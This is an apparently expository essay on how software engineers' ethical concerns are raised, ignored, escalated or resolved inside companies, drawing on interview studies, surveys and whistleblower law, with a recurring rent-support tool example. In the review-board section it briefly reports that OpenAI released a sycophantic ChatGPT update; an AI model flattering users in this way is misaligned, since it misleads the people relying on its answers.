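A manager may agree with a concern and still refuse to act. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them about their ethical concerns at work. One engineer's boss wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their personal phones. The engineer proposed switching the tracking off whenever someone left the site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as too much work.

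According to Deng and colleagues, people who check for bias or privacy problems often have to work within schedules and budgets set by the product's developers, which leaves time only for superficial checks. Managers also push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues replied that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. This argument is weaker when the harm falls on someone outside the company, such as a wrongly rejected family.

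If a company has a review board with the power to stop a launch, that board is the last chance to do so. A board that can only advise might ask for a warning in the documentation and let the launch go ahead. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to ChatGPT even though its expert testers felt uneasy about it.

A concern can get lost even if nobody is hostile to it. If the developer, the manager, the head of product and the board would each independently act on 70% of concerns, all four would act on only 24%.

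Rakova and colleagues also presented their early findings at a workshop, where several groups recommended a veto that no other consideration could override. They wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to investors, to have this veto. It would have stopped the rent-support launch, but it would also let one mistaken employee block a useful product. A company could instead pause a launch until a named executive had accepted the risk in writing. This would not guarantee a better decision, but the executive could not later claim not to have known about the problem.

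### Small faults and large objections

Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve when they called more of the company's business into question. These are four of the cases their interviewees described:

| Object of the concern | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | An error affecting the safety of construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
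| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that could deny people insurance | The client rejected an alternative and the engineer resigned |
| A product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | The engineer left and expected the project to fail |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in objecting |

The crane company had a strong reason to listen because several well-publicised accidents had happened recently. The engineer in the insurance case suggested a third answer, "maybe", for properties close to a boundary. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work.

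The rent-support developer's concern could be treated as a fault in the tool or as an objection to the whole product, depending on the remedy. Collecting more examples would fix the tool, but leaving all rejections to caseworkers would remove much of the reason for buying it.

Engineers volunteered for this study, so it can't show how often companies ignore concerns. It also covered software in general, although most interviewees worked on systems that were "smart" in some way. Its main contribution is to show that getting a problem fixed is often harder than recognising it. Training and checklists that help developers find problems will achieve little if developers have no power to get them fixed.

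### More awareness, but little priority

Developers seem more likely than before to recognise such problems. In many studies from 2019 to 2022, developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until researchers asked. Deng and colleagues report that participants in later studies, including those with no official duties in this area, could more often explain why these issues mattered. Companies have also created specialist jobs, made fairness testing more routine and, in some cases, counted good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

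Most of this evidence compares different groups of people. For example, a 2024 survey found that more practitioners considered fairness important than Holstein and colleagues had found several years earlier, but the two surveys recruited different kinds of respondents.

Repeat interviews are better evidence of change. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Deng and colleagues report that 26 people took part both times, and that they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. Because these were the same people, a difference between samples can't explain the shift they reported. But fewer than half of the original group returned, and people who had lost interest may have been less willing to return. The 26 were also describing attitudes around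 them, which may have changed more than their companies' decisions. ChatGPT appeared between the two rounds, so the shift may partly reflect public debate.

Greater awareness has not brought much more support. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development, and the complaint appears in both early and recent studies. Teams are short of staff, and people who take on work beyond their own jobs to compensate often burn out. A similar number of studies found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the training to do it well.

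The figure of 120 counts studies in which the complaint appears, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Many of those studies recruited people whose job is to raise concerns. These people have an interest in asking for more staff, but they are also well placed to know how often managers turn them down.

### Start-ups and large firms

Deng and colleagues found that start-ups have more trouble supporting this work than large technology companies do, even though a concern should reach the top quickly in a start-up, where few managers stand between a developer and the founder. In one of the studies they reviewed, people at small firms understood the value of testing for bias, but the pressure to survive left them little time for it. One person Widder and colleagues interviewed recalled an employer that sold user data to advertisers when it was desperate for revenue.

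Small consultancies also depend on keeping their clients happy, and an engineer there may have no colleague who shares the concern. At the time, only one of the 21 interviewees worked for one of the largest technology companies, and several described feeling isolated.

Large companies can afford specialists, but they also move them around. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that frequent reorganisations made it hard for ethics workers to keep the knowledge and relationships they relied on. A manager who promises to fix the rent-support tool after launch may have moved to another team by then. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) reports that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying it had moved individual workers into product teams. Specialists in a product team may hear about problems earlier, but they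 may report to the manager whose launch they want to delay.

### Arguments that persuade managers

Practitioners in the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed named four things that could win more support: reducing the effort involved, showing that customers want the work done, protecting the company's reputation and long-term profits, and complying with regulation.

Arguments about saving effort appeal to managers because they don't have to give anything up. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees worried that a face identification system would be used for surveillance. He pointed out that his team was too small to build it, and persuaded managers to build a simpler system that checks whether two pictures show the same person. The rent-support developer could similarly argue that leaving rejections to caseworkers takes less engineering than retraining the model.

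Customer demand works best when the customers are the people who would be harmed. Some companies put more work into explaining their models' decisions after customers asked for explanations. But an engineer who suggested making a virtual-reality product usable with one hand was told that "nobody asked for it". The rent-support tool's customer is the city, which may care more about speed than about errors that affect a tenth of applicants.

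In Rakova and colleagues' interviews, disastrous publicity was the most common reason for companies to act. Some interviewees used this in meetings, asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out about a problem. The threat is less convincing at a small company that sells software to public offices and has never attracted press attention.

Regulation is probably the strongest of the four, because it doesn't depend on a manager's sympathy or a customer's interest. European practitioners were consistently more aware of these issues, and often said they had learned about them from EU privacy law. Companies also hire specialists and write policies to prepare for laws not yet in force. The risk of being sued over a defective product could have a similar effect.

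### Paperwork without better products

A company can respond to any of these arguments by producing documents and leaving its product unchanged. A team can run a quick bias check and ignore the result, or publish principles to reassure customers and journalists. Companies can respond to regulation in the same way. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) cites research by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that much corporate privacy work was symbolic, complying with the law on the surface but failing to protect consumers. Deng and colleagues cite similar research on American employment law, which found that vague rules against discrimination encouraged companies to set up procedures. Courts then accepted those procedures as evidence of diligence, even where companies treated people no differently. The rent-support company could likewise record the 23% error rate in a report and still launch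 on time.

Vague rules don't always have this effect. Rakova and colleagues cite a study of corporate privacy by Bamberger and Mulligan, who found that ambiguity made companies rely on their own privacy experts and gave those experts more power. The two findings are compatible if some companies let their experts change decisions and others only have them fill in forms.

Deng and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators ask for fewer exhaustive reports and instead require companies to justify trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Under that rule, someone at the rent-support company would have to explain why a 23% error rate was acceptable. Some executives would sign anyway, but even an ignored report leaves evidence for a court or a journalist.

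The evidence for all four arguments comes mostly from practitioners' accounts of what persuaded their managers, so it can't show which argument leads to better products. A company could learn more by counting how many launches its review process has changed, delayed or stopped. If there are none after several years, the process is probably just a formality.

### Refusing and resigning

A developer whose manager rejects a concern can appeal to someone more senior, refuse the work, resign or tell outsiders, but all of these carry risks. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees quoted the organisation's code of ethics when asking senior managers to pause a project that matched people with employers it had not properly vetted. The interviewee also said that after an ethical concern came up, a director warned that a career in the aid sector was "pretty much over".

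Some engineers refused secretly. One, whose task was to get around spam filters, deliberately built something that worked badly. This avoids a confrontation, but managers never learn that anyone objected. An engineer working on hospital software refused openly, telling his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not rush out an update that could endanger patients. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Another company let any employee decline military work, so nobody had to risk their job to refuse it.

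Resigning stops a project only if the engineer is hard to replace. One client cancelled a project after a contractor left, but when another engineer turned down a contract, the company hired someone else. The engineer who had declined later thought it might have been more ethical to take the contract and do the work badly.

Money affects who can risk objecting. Engineers said that savings, a life insurance payment and parents who could help had made it easier. Those with children or medical conditions had more to lose, and in the United States a worker on an employer-sponsored visa who loses their job may have to leave the country if they don't find another quickly. Some people also found it harder to raise a concern because their boss was friendly.

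People may also overestimate what they would do. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. The question was hypothetical and concerned an extreme case. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics, so a flawed benefits tool would probably prompt far fewer resignations. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company but had not left.

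### Open letters and whistleblowers

Employees are harder to ignore or replace when they act together. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against their company's work on Project Maven, which used computer vision for the US Department of Defense. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that commitment in 2025, so even a successful protest may not have a lasting effect.

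People who speak publicly are more exposed. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 while trying to publish a paper on the environmental impact and biases of large language models. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* calls this a firing, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to punish staff who warn the public about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI employees spoke anonymously to a reporter about their doubts that their companies' strongest models could be released safely.

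Employees who report concerns now have more legal protection, but large gaps remain. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the most powerful models. These companies may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A catastrophic danger is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In May 2025, US senators proposed a broader federal law that would also protect people who report a serious danger to the public even if no existing rule has been broken.

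The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and normally respond within about three months. Workers can also go directly to a public authority. If they go to the press, the directive protects them only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

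The rent-support developer would get little help from California's act, because wrongly rejecting families one at a time doesn't meet its definition of a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law could apply if the developer had good reason to believe that the tool broke the law, for instance by discriminating against people because of their national origin. A higher error rate for non-native speakers might count as such discrimination, but the developer would probably need a lawyer to find out and has only a week before the launch.
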